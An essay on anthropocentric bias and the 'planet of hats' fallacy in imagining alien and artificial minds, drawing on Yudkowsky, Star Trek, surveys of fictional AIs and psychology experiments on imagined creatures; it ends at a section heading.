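# Anthropocentric bias in imagining alien and artificial minds, and the "planet of hats" fallacy

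## What is the "planet of hats" fallacy, and how does it differ from picturing aliens as humans?

Anthropocentric bias is the tendency to use humans as the standard for imagining or judging other minds. The "planet of hats" fallacy is the part of that bias that leads people to assume an unfamiliar group is far more uniform than it is, and that whatever makes it different from us defines it. The name comes from science fiction, where a spaceship's crew may land on a planet whose inhabitants all share one trait, the figurative "hat".

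TV Tropes' *Planet of Hats*, an entry on a wiki where volunteers catalogue storytelling conventions, defines the trope as a planet whose inhabitants all share one defining characteristic. For comparison, it offers Earth, with just under two hundred sovereign states, some 5,000 ethnicities and 7,000 living languages. The Klingons of the *Star Trek* films and television series are a familiar example. They are a warrior species who talk of honour and battle, and a viewer who meets a new one can guess most of what he will want. The humans in the same series are engineers, doctors, diplomats and winemakers, and the writers seldom sum them up in a word. A scriptwriter with a single episode to fill has reasons to use the trope, but it becomes a fallacy when someone believes that a group that exists, or may come to exist, is really that uniform.

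Anthropomorphism is related to both but distinct from them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the attribution of human-like properties, such as emotions, intentions or social capacities, to things that are not human, whether or not the attribution is correct. Saying that a thermostat wants the room warmer is anthropomorphizing, even as a joke. Anthropocentric bias often leads to anthropomorphism, but it can also lead people to deny that something has human-like properties. For example, someone who denies that an octopus is intelligent because it fails a puzzle designed for human hands is not anthropomorphizing the octopus, but is still judging it by a human standard.

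### Humans in funny suits

Science fiction readers have long used the phrase "human in a funny suit" for a fictional alien or machine that looks different but thinks like a human of the author's own culture. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes on AI and human rationality, used the phrase to make an argument about how people reason. He began by mocking screen aliens for having two legs, two eyes, noses and fluent English, but he argued that the fault lies in their minds rather than their shape. A creature of angular crystal is still a human in a funny suit if she thinks like an English speaker of the late twentieth century. Conversely, he found the buttoned-up Americans in the 1960 film *Psycho* more alien than most of the aliens he had seen on television.

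Yudkowsky's explanation starts from how people predict one another. They do this routinely, even though the human brain is far too complicated for anyone to model neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky argued that they can do it because each person has a brain of the same kind and can use it to imitate the other person's. He called this "empathic inference". The shortcut worked for our ancestors because human minds were the only ones they had to model in detail.

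People can imagine emotions they aren't feeling, as when a sad person recognises that someone else is angry. Yudkowsky argued that they do this by changing the settings of their own brain, while its machinery stays the same. A sad person can work out what an angry one will do because the sad person's brain can produce anger too, but it cannot produce an emotion for which it has no machinery. Similarly, one can describe an alien who grew up in four spatial dimensions, but no listener can rearrange their visual cortex to see as that alien would. Yudkowsky also imagined an alien with no sense of humour, baffled by a Marx Brothers film. He told his readers not to pity it, since they had never "antled", a verb he invented for something the alien enjoys and humans are unable to miss.

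The error is hard to catch because it does not feel like an assumption. Illustrators for old magazines drew alien invaders carrying off women in torn dresses. Yudkowsky pointed out that they had not reasoned about alien sexuality. They found the women attractive and treated this as a fact about the women alone, when it depended on the human viewer as well.

All this rests on argument, not experiment, and empathic inference is probably only part of the story. Freire and colleagues agree that people can easily draw on their own mental lives to interpret other things, but their review also lists other causes. One is a readiness to detect agents where there are none, which evolution may have favored because mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than overlooking a predator. Culture is another, and grammar may reinforce the habit: the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital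 of France" already treats a program as a speaker. Anecdotally, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who identified as mildly autistic reported working out other people's thoughts by the same learned reasoning they used for car engines, and suspected that this led to more anthropomorphism, not less as the theory would suggest.

People can correct this habit. Yudkowsky's example is natural selection, which builds complex machines without having emotions. Biologists spent decades from the 1960s onwards training themselves to stop treating it as a person with wishes, and Yudkowsky doubted they would have managed without decisive experiments and clear mathematics.

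### "A different fallacy"

In the discussion below the essay, one reader complained that fictional species are so often subsets of human culture, such as the warrior race, the science race, or the trader race. Another replied that TV Tropes calls this the planet of hats, and that it represents "a different fallacy" from the one in the essay. According to the reply, people assume that an unfamiliar group of things or people is much more homogeneous than it really is, and that the features that make it different from us are its only features.

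The commenter was right to call the "planet of hats" a different fallacy. Yudkowsky objects that imagined aliens are too much like us, while the commenter objects that they are too much like each other. Klingons have both faults, but either can occur alone. A novelist could give a crystal species the full human range of temperaments, including cowards, saints and bores, and its members would vary but still have human minds. Another could invent minds with no emotions or human senses and then make every individual identical.

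The reply introduced its second part with "more specifically", as if it were a special case of the first. It is better to keep the two apart, because a person can know that a group is varied and quarrelsome and still explain everything about it by its most distinctive feature. Historians do this. *The fallacy of difference, in science and art* (Galef, 2017) recounts that the historian David Hackett Fischer used the term "fallacy of difference" for conceiving of a group through its special characteristics to the exclusion of its generic ones. In one of his examples, scholars have been tempted to explain aspects of Indian civilization by the caste system, because caste is special to India, and to neglect features that India shares with other societies. Fischer also observed that only a small part of the Puritans' theology was Puritan in any special sense, and that much of it was simply Anglican.

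Writers of fiction can commit the same fallacy with a single character. In an earlier version of the essay, on the blog Rationally Speaking (2011), Galef described how an author ends up with a one-dimensional character. The author picks a trait, such as rebelliousness, and at each turn of the plot asks how a rebel would react, leaving out whatever the character would share with most other people. Applying that procedure to a whole species produces a planet of hats.

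Everyday use of the phrase blurs these distinctions. In the online forum thread *It was raining that afternoon on the Planet of the Hats*, a participant asked whether the complaint is that a whole world should have at least as much linguistic and cultural diversity as New Guinea, or that the differences from us are trivial, so that the planet is southern California with hats on. The second is Yudkowsky's complaint under another name.

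The participant also asked whether the trope would be justified if a separatist group had settled the planet only a few centuries ago and mass communication had kept its culture unified. TV Tropes allows much the same exception. So it is sometimes right to expect uniformity, and the fallacy is to expect it without a reason like this.

### Four errors and a worked example

A commenter objected to Yudkowsky's essay that "beware of assuming aliens are like you" is very weak advice, because a listener can only respond by becoming less certain of everything. A warning about one's judgement when drunk is more useful because it applies only at certain times. By the same reasoning, it helps to say exactly which features of an imagined mind are likely to be wrong.

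A simple statistical picture makes this possible. Each mind has a score for each trait, such as aggressiveness, patience or memory for faces. Each trait is an axis of difference, a line along which minds can vary. On every axis, a group of minds has an average and a within-group spread, which is how much its members differ from each other. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a member from the average. None of the writers above uses this picture. I use it only to distinguish the errors, its numbers are invented, and it works only if a strange mind can be scored at all.

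One mistake in imagining an alien group is to place its average too near the human one, as when a reader insists that any intelligent species must have a sense of humour. Placing the two close together is not always wrong, though. One commenter suggested that aliens might well share a few of our emotions, such as anger at freeloaders, if those emotions arose in a similar way and served a similar purpose.

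A person imagining aliens may also shift the human average, even by a lot, but only along axes on which humans already differ. Some people are fiercer than others, so a fierce species is easy to imagine. One commenter offered the Vulcans, *Star Trek*'s logical species, as an exception because they have no emotions. Others objected that Vulcans have emotions but repress them, as plenty of humans do, and that a human minus a known feature is easier to picture than a human with an extra one. Later in the discussion, several people marvelled at the report that octopuses taste with their suckers, until one of them noticed that taste is a familiar human experience, only moved to another part of the body. Some animals sense magnetic or electric fields, and the differences between people would not lead anyone to think of those senses. A full list of axes would have to cover the space of possible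 minds, meaning all the minds that could exist, evolved or built.

These two errors produce humans in funny suits. The planet of hats comes from two others, underestimating how much the group's members vary and treating the trait that sets the group apart as all there is to it. Psychologists report an error similar to the first in how people see other human groups. In the out-group homogeneity effect, people tend to see groups they don't belong to as less varied than their own.

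Aggressiveness can illustrate the effect of spread. In this example, scores follow a bell curve, on a scale where humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The aliens average 1, so they are more aggressive than humans on average. How individual aliens compare with humans also depends on the aliens' spread. The table compares a spread as wide as the human one with a spread a fifth as wide.

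| | Alien standard deviation 1 | Alien standard deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range that holds the middle 95% of aliens | about −1 to 3 | about 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Aliens milder than the average human | 16% | about 3 in 10 million |
| Aliens above 2, a score that about 2% of humans exceed | 16% | about 3 in 10 million |
| Chance that a random alien is more aggressive than a random human | 76% | 84% |

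The bottom row comes from the difference between the two scores. That difference averages 1, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations: √(1 + 1), or about 1.41, in the first case and √(1 + 0.04), or about 1.02, in the second. The chance that the difference is above zero is then 76% in the first case and 84% in the second. The gap is small because humans vary in both cases. Even if every alien were identical, the chance would still be about 84%. So a person who gets the spread badly wrong will do nearly as well as anyone else at guessing which of two strangers, one human and one alien, is fiercer.

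Assuming the narrow spread leads to errors in statements about all the aliens, or about the unusual ones. If the spread is wide, about one alien in six is gentler than the average human, so "they are a warrior species" is a poor guide to any particular alien. An observer who assumes the narrow spread also overlooks the most dangerous individuals, expecting practically no alien above 2 when a sixth of them are.

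The design that members of a species share does not imply a narrow spread among them. Humans all have a capacity for anger, for example, but range from placid to violent. Yudkowsky stressed that human brains are built very much alike. In a species that reproduces sexually, each child combines parts from two parents, and the parts would not fit together if everyone carried different complex machinery. (He left open whether this would hold for aliens that swap small pieces of genetic material, as bacteria do, or live in colonies.) This argument concerns which machinery the members have, and so which axes apply to them, but it does not determine where each member falls on those axes.

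Treating one trait as a summary of the whole species is a separate error, which becomes visible only when several traits are compared. Suppose there are twenty traits, and aliens have the same average and spread as humans on all of them except aggression, where the spread is the same but the alien average is one standard deviation higher. The difference between two minds can be measured by squaring the gap on each trait, in standard deviations, and adding the squares. The expected total is 40 for two random humans, because each person's variation contributes 1 per trait, and 41 for a random human and a random alien. The species difference in aggression therefore accounts for 1/41 of the expected total, and ordinary individual variation accounts for the rest. Species differences would account for a larger share if the aliens differed from us on many traits, but then no single trait would summarize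 them either.

*World of Hats*, an episode of the podcast Writing Excuses, includes an exercise in which listeners add an outlier, such as a Klingon belly-dancer, to a favourite monoculture. This does little to correct the lack of variation within a species, because one exception among billions barely changes the overall spread. It does more to correct the habit of defining a species by a single trait. Dancing is not the opposite of aggressiveness, so the dancer may be as fierce as any other Klingon, but a writer cannot imagine her by asking what a warrior would do.

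The picture also applies to artificial minds, as long as one specifies the group. A large language model is an AI system trained first to predict text, most of it written by humans, and then to act as an assistant or agent. A model is one such trained system, and an instance is one running copy of it, with its own instructions and conversation. The instances of one model form a group, and so do all existing models, but there is no reason to expect the same amount of variation in both groups.

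The human average is also a less obviously wrong starting point for these systems than for a species from another planet. In the 2008 discussion, someone asked how alien an intelligence would be if it had grown up in our culture, under pressure to deal well with us. Large language models fit that description fairly closely. But their fluency makes the estimate harder because it encourages what Freire and colleagues call linguistic pareidolia. People get the impression of a human-like mind from text that resembles the products of human thought, much as they see faces in clouds. That impression can be stronger than the evidence for any particular capacity, so each trait needs to be checked separately.

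## Why do fictional aliens and machines so often share one trait?

Writers tend to build an alien species or a race of robots out of something they already know about people, and a single trait is the quickest thing to borrow. The habit is much older than *Star Trek*. *Imagining the Alien* (Djorgovski, 2025) traces it back to gods who looked and dressed like people and knew no more about nature than their worshippers did. It also discusses the Great Moon Hoax of 1835, in which the newspaper *The Sun* ran six articles crediting invented lunar discoveries to the astronomer Sir John Herschel. The articles described lunar humans with fur and bat-like wings, living among animals much like those on Earth.

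Scientists made similar mistakes. In 1877 Giovanni Schiaparelli thought he saw lines on Mars, and Percival Lowell later mapped them as the irrigation canals of an advanced civilization, though they were an optical illusion. The radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi believed Martians were sending him the letter M in Morse code.

H. G. Wells used Martians more deliberately. He meant *The War of the Worlds* (1897) partly as a commentary on imperialism, and his invaders do to England what European empires had done elsewhere. Djorgovski sees them as a projection of human fears and history, and traces the same themes through film and television. He adds that "AI is the new Martians," meaning that popular culture now treats artificial intelligence the same way.

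Most of this history concerns aliens written as humans in costume, but it also includes aliens who are all alike, such as Wells's Martians. None of them has a name or a distinct temperament, and the reader never hears of one who opposed the invasion.

Djorgovski suspects that human minds may be unable to imagine aliens and machines much stranger than those in fiction. He also suggests that audiences like the familiar, and compares the popularity of *Star Wars* to that of fast food. His examples fit both explanations, since a writer who could imagine something stranger might still expect it not to sell.

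### Klingons, Vulcans, gangsters and robots

The Klingons began as stand-ins for the Soviet Union. According to TV Tropes' *Planet Of Hats / Star Trek*, they were mostly generic villains at first, and writers elaborated their warrior culture after the Soviet Union fell. An early exception was Kor, the commander in the first Klingon episode, who loved battle, respected a worthy opponent and despised the apparently spineless people he had come to rule. In the later series nearly all Klingons resemble him, so one character's temperament became that of a species. Similarly, Guinan, the bartender in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, was a good listener, and SlashFilm's *Why Do All Klingons Dress The Same?* points out that listening later became a trait of her whole species. Viewers have met only three members of that species, and one of them hated listening.

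The writers made the Klingons more aggressive and more concerned with honour than most humans, though humans vary a good deal on both traits. Klingons vary somewhat too. They include a lawyer, a scientist, and a restaurant owner who plays a concertina-like instrument for his customers. Worf, a Klingon raised by humans, takes honour more seriously than many other Klingons and is disappointed in them. But while the writers gave Klingons different occupations, they still explained their behaviour by their warrior nature. The lawyer treats the courtroom as a battlefield, and the scientist describes research as a fight against ignorance. Human scientists also talk about fighting ignorance, but nobody treats this as evidence that humans are a warrior species.

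Vulcans don't always manage to repress their emotions. In the 1967 episode "Amok Time", Spock loses control of himself under a mating drive and fights his captain, apparently to the death. In the fictional history, the Vulcans were once violent and adopted logic as a discipline. The Romulans, who descend from the same ancestors, became secretive and scheming instead. The Vulcans' defining trait is therefore self-control, which varies widely among humans, and the Romulans are good evidence that Vulcans learn it.

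TV Tropes contributors note that Spock was a hellraiser by Vulcan standards, while Tuvok, an officer in a later series, was unusually stiff. Vulcans may differ more in what they feel than in how they behave. A Vulcan who feels little would look much the same to a visitor as one who hides strong feelings.

In the Star Trek episode "A Piece of the Action" (1968), the crew visit a planet whose people have modelled their society on a book about 1920s Chicago gangsters. The hosts of Writing Excuses trace the trope's name to this episode. TV Tropes contributors argue that the trait these people really share is imitation, rather than the more obvious gangsterism. In one comic-book sequel they have started dressing like the starship's crew, and in another they have devoted themselves to democracy.

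Humans also imitate each other, some more than others, so this trait is familiar too. But a talent for copying would not by itself make everyone alike. The planet is uniform because its people all copied one book, and they might have become quite varied if they'd had a library. They also don't share aims, even though they share a way of life, since the plot depends on rival bosses who want each other's territory.

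Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its robots are biological workers made in a factory, who obey for years and then revolt, killing every human but one. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) interprets human-like robots of this kind as reflections of slave labour and racial discrimination. On that reading, the robots are defined by how obedient they are, and humans vary in this too, since enslaved people have both submitted and rebelled.

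Čapek's robots have a better reason to be alike than Klingons do, because one company makes them. Even so, some differ from the rest because one of the company's scientists has made them more human, and at the end two robots fall in love. As a safety measure, the factory's director plans to build robots with different colours and languages in different countries, so that they will hate each other and never unite, but the robots revolt before he can do so.

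Fictional machines may rebel so often because of what people want from them. Kanta Dihal, of the University of Cambridge, argues that our hopes for AI require machines with human-like qualities, and that these qualities would also let the machines choose not to fulfil those hopes. For example, a robot that can run a household on its own judgement could also decide to leave.

### Surveys of fictional machines

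Famous examples may be cruder than most, so broader surveys of stories about machines are useful. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) drew on 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted the basic hopes and fears in them into four pairs.

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
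| Machines that fulfil one's desires | Humans becoming redundant to each other |
| Power over others | Machines turning against us |

In each pair, control separates the hope from the fear. The 300 works yielded only four pairs partly because Cave and Dihal set out to classify hopes and fears about machines, which naturally concern what machines might do for people or to them. A story about an uprising could still contain robots with very different characters.

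Osawa and colleagues chose 115 fictional AIs with help from critics and a writer from a Japanese science fiction association, and scored each on traits such as consciousness, language ability, friendliness and human shape. They then used principal component analysis, which combines related traits into a smaller number of axes and measures how much of the total variation each accounts for. The first two axes, which they called "intelligence" and "humanity", accounted for 43.3% of the variation. If the traits had been unrelated, any two axes would have accounted for roughly a fifth. So the traits of fictional AIs do tend to vary together, though more than half of the variation lies outside those two axes.

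The human-like AI was the largest of their four types, with 46 of the 115, and most of these served as metaphors for people. The sample probably understates how common such characters are, because the experts were instructed to look for unusual AIs and avoid near-duplicates. The novelist John Scalzi observes in *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI* that nearly all AIs in films have minds modelled on ours. But Osawa and colleagues took only the most distinctive AI from each work, so their data can't show how much the robots within one story differ.

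In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) also found two axes. They analyzed the synopses of 113 films, 565 pages in total, with software that groups passages by vocabulary. One axis runs from individual machines to whole systems, and the other from machines that help humanity to machines that threaten it. The largest of the six groups, "antagonist", contained 27% of the classified text.

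That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is a share of text, not of films, and much of that text comes from the *Terminator* series. The group's typical words include "door", "truck", "gun" and "run", which suggest a chase and would also appear in a thriller without machines. The opposite group, "support", draws just as heavily on *Star Wars*.

### Why writers do it

The most obvious cause is lack of time. On *Writing Excuses*, the television writer Margaret Dunlap estimated that an episode like the gangster one leaves about 20 minutes for the alien culture, which exists to serve as a metaphor. She thought the planet would have been more complex if the show had spent a whole season there. The later *Star Trek* series partly support her view. *Deep Space Nine* returned repeatedly to the militaristic Cardassians, who became varied enough to include loyal officials, schemers and a man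 who tried to shame his government into admitting its atrocities.

But more screen time can also strengthen the shared trait. The Ferengi first appeared as dangerous pirates, and later writers turned them into comic traders obsessed with profit. The same writers then added exceptions, such as Nog, who decides he has no talent for business and joins the human-led Starfleet.

A single trait also makes a species easier for viewers and writers to remember. *Star Trek* has hundreds of species, and SlashFilm argues that "Vulcans are devoted to logic" is easier to keep track of than an eleven-volume history of Vulcan civilization. Familiar settings also save money. Desilu, the studio behind the original series, had already made *The Untouchables*, a drama about Chicago gangsters, and old suits and city streets are cheaper than a new civilization. Finally, an alien on television usually has an actor's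 face. Make-up can add a ridged forehead, but the audience still reads the character through human expressions, so an actor could do little with an emotion that no human face can show.

Novelists are not limited by money or actors. The novelist Tim Pratt, in Uncanny Magazine's *Would I Lie to You?*, complained of alien monocultures and found them more often on screen than in print, as one would expect if money and actors were part of the cause. Pratt still sympathised with the writers, because inventing one alien species is hard enough without inventing its ten thousand cultural variants, and a plausible range of them would distract the reader.

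Defenders also argue that a uniform species is useful to a writer. If everyone on a planet is greedy, an episode can explore greed by comparing them with the human crew. Redshirts Always Die's *Defending Star Trek's Planet of Hats trope* calls the Ferengi the series' most insightful addition because they show how humans might look to aliens. This is a fair defence of a fable, but according to the same article, the Ferengi were meant to be frightening villains and were too exaggerated for anyone to take seriously.

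The fable can also teach people to stereotype real groups. One of the Writing Excuses hosts worried that it takes only a few steps to get from a planet where everyone wears a hat to a country where no one is trustworthy, and from there to an ethnicity where everyone is stupid.

### Could a whole planet be like that?

Some fans argue that the trope is realistic. *Star Trek* offers a reason, since a planet there generally has to unite politically before it can join the interstellar community. This would explain why visitors deal with one government per planet, but not why its people share a temperament. Conquest could make people more alike, since a conqueror can impose a language, a school system and a uniform, but it would probably change public behaviour more than private character.

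Trade might make planets specialise. *Are "planet of hats" realistic?*, a question on a site for scientific speculation, compares such planets to Silicon Valley, Hollywood and Wall Street. But the questioner also pointed out that close trading links spread ideas and make places more alike, as has happened to modern cities. Global media would have the same effect. Both reduce the differences between places, but each place can still have a wide mixture of people, just as Hollywood has plumbers as well as film-makers.

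SlashFilm points out that a species wholly devoted to combat could never have built starships, because somebody has to design the engines and work in the hospitals. This rules out a planet where everyone has the same occupation, but people of similar character can learn different jobs, so it doesn't quite rule out a planet where everyone has the same temperament.

A small founding group, the exception mentioned earlier, would have to keep its culture intact. In Pratt's novels, the opposite happens to the Liars, an alien species that lost its home world long ago and scattered into bands that remember little of their original cultures. Each band invented its own history, so the Liars now include refugees, pirates, missionaries and a sect that claims to practise radical honesty.

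A uniform species is most convincing when someone has made it uniform. The Jem'Hadar in *Deep Space Nine* are all eager soldiers because their rulers engineered them to be. The Borg, who abduct members of other species and join them to a collective mind, are uniform because they have almost no separate selves. Dunlap considered this sameness the source of their menace, and noticed that the writers had to complicate the Borg once one of them, Seven of Nine, became a regular character. If a hive mind really is one mind with many bodies, it is an individual, so there is no group whose members could be compared for variation.

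A varied species could also look uniform to a visitor. Redshirts Always Die suggests that the aliens of *Star Trek* may be as diverse as humans, who are bad at seeing it. The visitor might also meet an unrepresentative group. Suppose that, of the more varied aliens in the earlier table, only those above 2 for aggressiveness join the space fleet. The crews would average about 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, and anyone who met only crews would conclude that the species was fierce and uniform. If humans chose their crews by the same rule, those crews would average about 2.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.34, and the aliens would conclude much the same about us.

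This excuse only partly applies to the Klingons. Many of them presumably dress alike because they serve in the imperial forces, but most people shown on their home planet also wear the same clothes and hold the same beliefs.

### Stranger and more varied aliens

Some novelists have avoided defining their aliens by the usual traits. In Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961), the alien is an ocean that covers a planet. Scientists have studied it for generations without agreeing on what it is doing. It produces living copies of people from the astronauts' memories, and neither the astronauts nor the reader ever learns why. Lem gave the ocean no recognisable motive, and because there is only one, it has no fellow aliens to share a trait with.

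The aliens in Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's *Roadside Picnic* (1972) never appear. They have visited Earth, ignored its inhabitants and left behind objects that people try to understand and use. Djorgovski compares these people to ants dealing with the crumbs of a picnic, and praises both novels for depicting aliens with no interest in humans. But indifference is a human attitude too. People vary in how much they notice ants, and the title relies on readers knowing what it is like not to care.

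*The Mote in God's Eye* (1974), by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, explains its aliens, the Moties, in detail. Most Moties must become pregnant from time to time or die, so their population keeps outgrowing its resources and their civilization keeps collapsing. People differ in how much they want children, but none of them dies for lack of a pregnancy, so the differences between humans would not suggest this trait. The species is varied, with physically distinct castes that include engineers, warriors and mediators, although each caste comes close to having a single defining trait.

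Jack Vance found variety in culture. In *The Languages of Pao* (1958), the rulers of a placid, uniform planet raise groups of children in specially invented languages to turn them into warriors, technicians and merchants. The planet acquires several hats, each with a cause, but Vance's characters are human, so he did not try to go beyond human minds. Pratt's Liars also differ greatly from band to band, but Pratt describes them as clever, playful explorers, rather like humans.

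Making aliens incomprehensible can also be a way to avoid working out how they think, and a reader can't easily tell a truly strange mind from one the writer left blank. Djorgovski follows Arthur C. Clarke's aliens from *Childhood's End* (1953), where they bring gifts and want something in return, to *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), where their ship passes through the solar system and ignores every attempt to communicate. The later aliens are less like us, but Clarke also describes much less about them that could be wrong.

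Lem took more of a risk, because he described the ocean's behaviour at length, along with the theories that failed to explain it. Niven and Pournelle took a different risk by explaining how Moties live and what they want. A reader can therefore check how alien the Moties are, and will find that they bargain, keep secrets and fear for their families' future much as people do.

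## What do people invent when asked to imagine a non-human creature or mind?

Aliens in books and films are an imperfect guide to what people can imagine, because novelists write for readers and screenwriters have to work within a budget. Psychologists have tested imagination more directly by asking people to draw an animal from another planet, which doesn't have to serve a plot or fit an actor in a costume.

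### Animals from another planet

The psychologist Thomas Ward published the best-known of these experiments in 1994. He asked college students to draw an animal that might live on another planet, then a second member of its species, and then a member of a different species. Most of the creatures were symmetric and had eyes and limbs. Ward used the term "structured imagination" for the way existing concepts shape newly imagined things.

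The extra drawings are the most relevant to the planet of hats. Students often changed a creature's features when they drew a different species, but rarely when they drew a second member of the same species. They gave the other planet's creatures Earth-like bodies and an Earth-like pattern of variation, with large differences between species and small ones within them.

The students had some reason to draw the two creatures alike. Asking for a second member of the same species is nearly the same as asking for something that looks similar, and on Earth two members of a species usually have the same number of legs. A drawing also shows little besides a body. A student who drew two identical creatures may have imagined one as timid and the other as a bully, but counting limbs would not have revealed that difference.

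Ward also asked students to draw creatures beyond their wildest imagination, and they still drew symmetrical creatures with eyes and legs. He found the same tendency in science fiction authors, so inexperience doesn't explain it. He and his colleagues later found it in gifted adolescents, and other researchers have found it in young children and design engineers.

In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) asked some students to draw alien animals without special instructions and others to make theirs as wildly different from Earth animals as they could. Both groups were highly, and equally, likely to draw symmetric creatures with standard senses and appendages. But the second group introduced more novelties, particularly in the number of sense organs and appendages. For example, a creature might have five eyes.

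For another group, Ward and Sifonis dropped the word "animal" and asked for things that might live on another planet, at first without requesting a drawing. These students were more likely to leave out the standard senses and appendages, but 75% still produced creatures that had them. So part of the likeness to Earth animals comes from the request, since someone who hears "animal" will naturally supply an animal's parts, but much of the likeness remains when the request is broader.

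*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* raises a more general version of this objection. When experimenters ask for a familiar kind of thing, the request itself may bring familiar examples to mind. The researchers instead showed people a set of abstract shapes, told them that the shapes formed one category, and asked for another member. Some sets included a shape that didn't fit. The researchers expected the odd shape to prompt more imaginative answers, but it didn't. People who had to explain their thinking did give more imaginative answers. A single atypical alien character, such as a Klingon belly-dancer, may not make a writer more imaginative either, though an odd character is very different from an odd shape.

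Ward's group also found that people draw a creature with a more human body when it has a human-like mind. Students first listed attributes that distinguish humans from other animals and rated how central each was to being human. Other students then drew extraterrestrials that had to have some of these attributes. The creatures had more human bodies when the required attribute was one the raters considered central, such as intelligence, emotional complexity or opposable thumbs, than when it was less central or when there was no required attribute.

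That result is unsurprising because thumbs are part of a human body. But an intelligent creature doesn't need to look like a person. The students knew intelligence mainly from humans, and they gave the new creature a human shape too. They could have drawn any shape, so the cost of make-up can't be the whole reason that intelligent aliens on television look like us.

### Where the parts come from

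Ward explained his results with what he called the path of least resistance. Inventing an animal from nothing is hard, and the easiest way to start is to think of a particular animal and transfer its properties to the new one. People could start from the abstract idea of an animal, or from an unusual animal such as a bat, but Ward expected most to start from an example that came to mind quickly, such as a dog.

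He and his colleagues tested this with two separate groups of students. Thirty students each listed the first 20 animals they could think of. They named 147 different animals, and 28 of the students listed the cat. Another 71 students drew a creature from a planet very different from Earth, handed in the drawing, and then wrote down anything that had influenced it. Forty-five of the 71, or 63%, named at least one specific Earth animal. They named 32 different animals, and all but the goldfish, pterodactyl and slug were also on the first group's lists. Other influences, such as science fiction books and films, appeared in 19% of the statements.

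The animals that more people listed were generally the ones that more people used as models. This held when the researchers changed the task so that familiar animals suited it less well, and when they encouraged students to be as creative as possible. They found the same pattern for imaginary tools and fruit. But most of the correlations were only moderate, and even the most popular model influenced just 12 of the 71 students. So although people tend to start from examples they recall easily, they don't all start from the same one.

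Students gave these reports after drawing, so they may have forgotten an influence or invented one. The researchers did exclude statements in which a student only noticed a resemblance afterwards. Some evidence also suggests that such reports are accurate. When Ward had earlier asked students to draw extraterrestrials with feathers, those who reported relying on birds drew more birdlike creatures than those who reported a different approach.

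People also copy examples that an experimenter has just shown them, even after instructions to avoid it. Engineers designing spill-proof cups and students inventing toys have both done this. In a drawing experiment with 140 children and 60 adults, every sample animal had antennae, four legs and a tail. The more samples the children saw, the more likely they were to add antennae to their own animals, and older children and adults were more original when they had seen fewer samples. Watching one warlike species after another might have a similar effect on a viewer's idea of aliens, but the experiment did not test whether people copy temperament.

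Shen and Gil (2023), in *How to Build a Hybrid*, pointed out that creatures like the mermaid are a problem for Ward's account because their design doesn't come from a single familiar thing. They gave art and design students pairs of words for familiar objects, asked them to draw a hybrid of each pair, and collected 356 drawings.

Shen and Gil had predicted the overall shapes of these hybrids from a ranking that puts human-like shapes first, followed by dog-like, car-like, knife-like and tree-like ones, and then things such as sponges, which have no recognisable plan. They expected people to prefer a recognisable plan to none, to take it from one of the two objects, and to choose the object higher in the ranking. A hybrid of a man and a tree, for example, should usually be a man with branches rather than a tree with a face. The drawings strongly supported all three predictions. So people tend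 to favour the human shape when one of the objects is a human, even though they weren't asked to draw anything intelligent.

### A new category with an old spread

Ward's account explains why one creature looks as it does, but not how much others of its kind should vary. Jern and Kemp (2013), in *A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation*, offered a theory that covers both. They proposed that people store what they know about a category as a probability distribution, a record of how likely each combination of features is, and invent something new by drawing a sample from it.

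One of their examples concerns salads. Suppose that all Greek salads contain olives and no Caesar salads do. Anyone can then tell the two apart by looking for olives, but this isn't enough to make a Greek salad, because a bowl of olives is a poor one. The cook also has to know about the tomatoes and cucumbers. Let *x* be a possible new item, *c* the category that someone has asked for, and *D* all the examples seen so far. The probability of producing *x* is then

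p(x | c, D) = p(x, c | D) / Σₓ p(x, c | D)

This is the probability that the item and the category occur together, divided by the sum of that probability over every item the category could contain.

Jern and Kemp do not discuss aliens, but a Klingon made of nothing except honour and battle is much like the bowl of olives.

Inventing a whole category takes more steps. A person learns what each known category is like, works out what those categories have in common, creates a new category that shares it, and then produces members of the new category. Jern and Kemp express this as

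p(x, θ | D) = p(x | θ) × p(θ | D)

Here θ (theta) stands for the new category's properties, such as its average and variance. The term p(θ | D) is the probability of inventing a category with those properties, given the known categories, and p(x | θ) is the probability of producing the member *x* from that category. Their product is the probability of inventing both the category and that member.

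An invented category can take its spread from the known categories. In the simplest case that Jern and Kemp illustrate, two known categories have different averages but equal variances, and the invented category gets a new average and the same variance.

A made-up example shows how this would produce drawings like those of Ward's students. Suppose someone knows three kinds of beetle, with average lengths of 10, 20 and 30 millimetres, and has noticed that lengths within each kind have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. The three averages have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. To invent a new kind, this person draws its average length from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, perhaps getting 26, and keeps the within-kind standard deviation of 1. Two beetles of the new kind then typically differ in length by √(1 + 1), or about 1.4 millimetres, while two beetles from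 separately invented kinds typically differ by √(2 × (100 + 1)), or about 14 millimetres. The imaginary beetles vary about ten times as much between kinds as within them because the person took both spreads from real beetles.

Jern and Kemp tested their theory in two pairs of experiments. In one pair, people produced new members of a category. In the other, they saw members of several related categories and then invented a new category. Their creations reflected the distribution of features in the examples. Jern and Kemp argue that sampling explains these results better than several alternatives.

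Ward's account and theirs are compatible. The animals that come to mind first could be the ones a person samples most often, and copying a single cat is a crude way of sampling. But a person who copies only one cat learns nothing about how much cats vary, so the spread has to come from knowing about several cats.

### Carrying the guess over from bodies to minds

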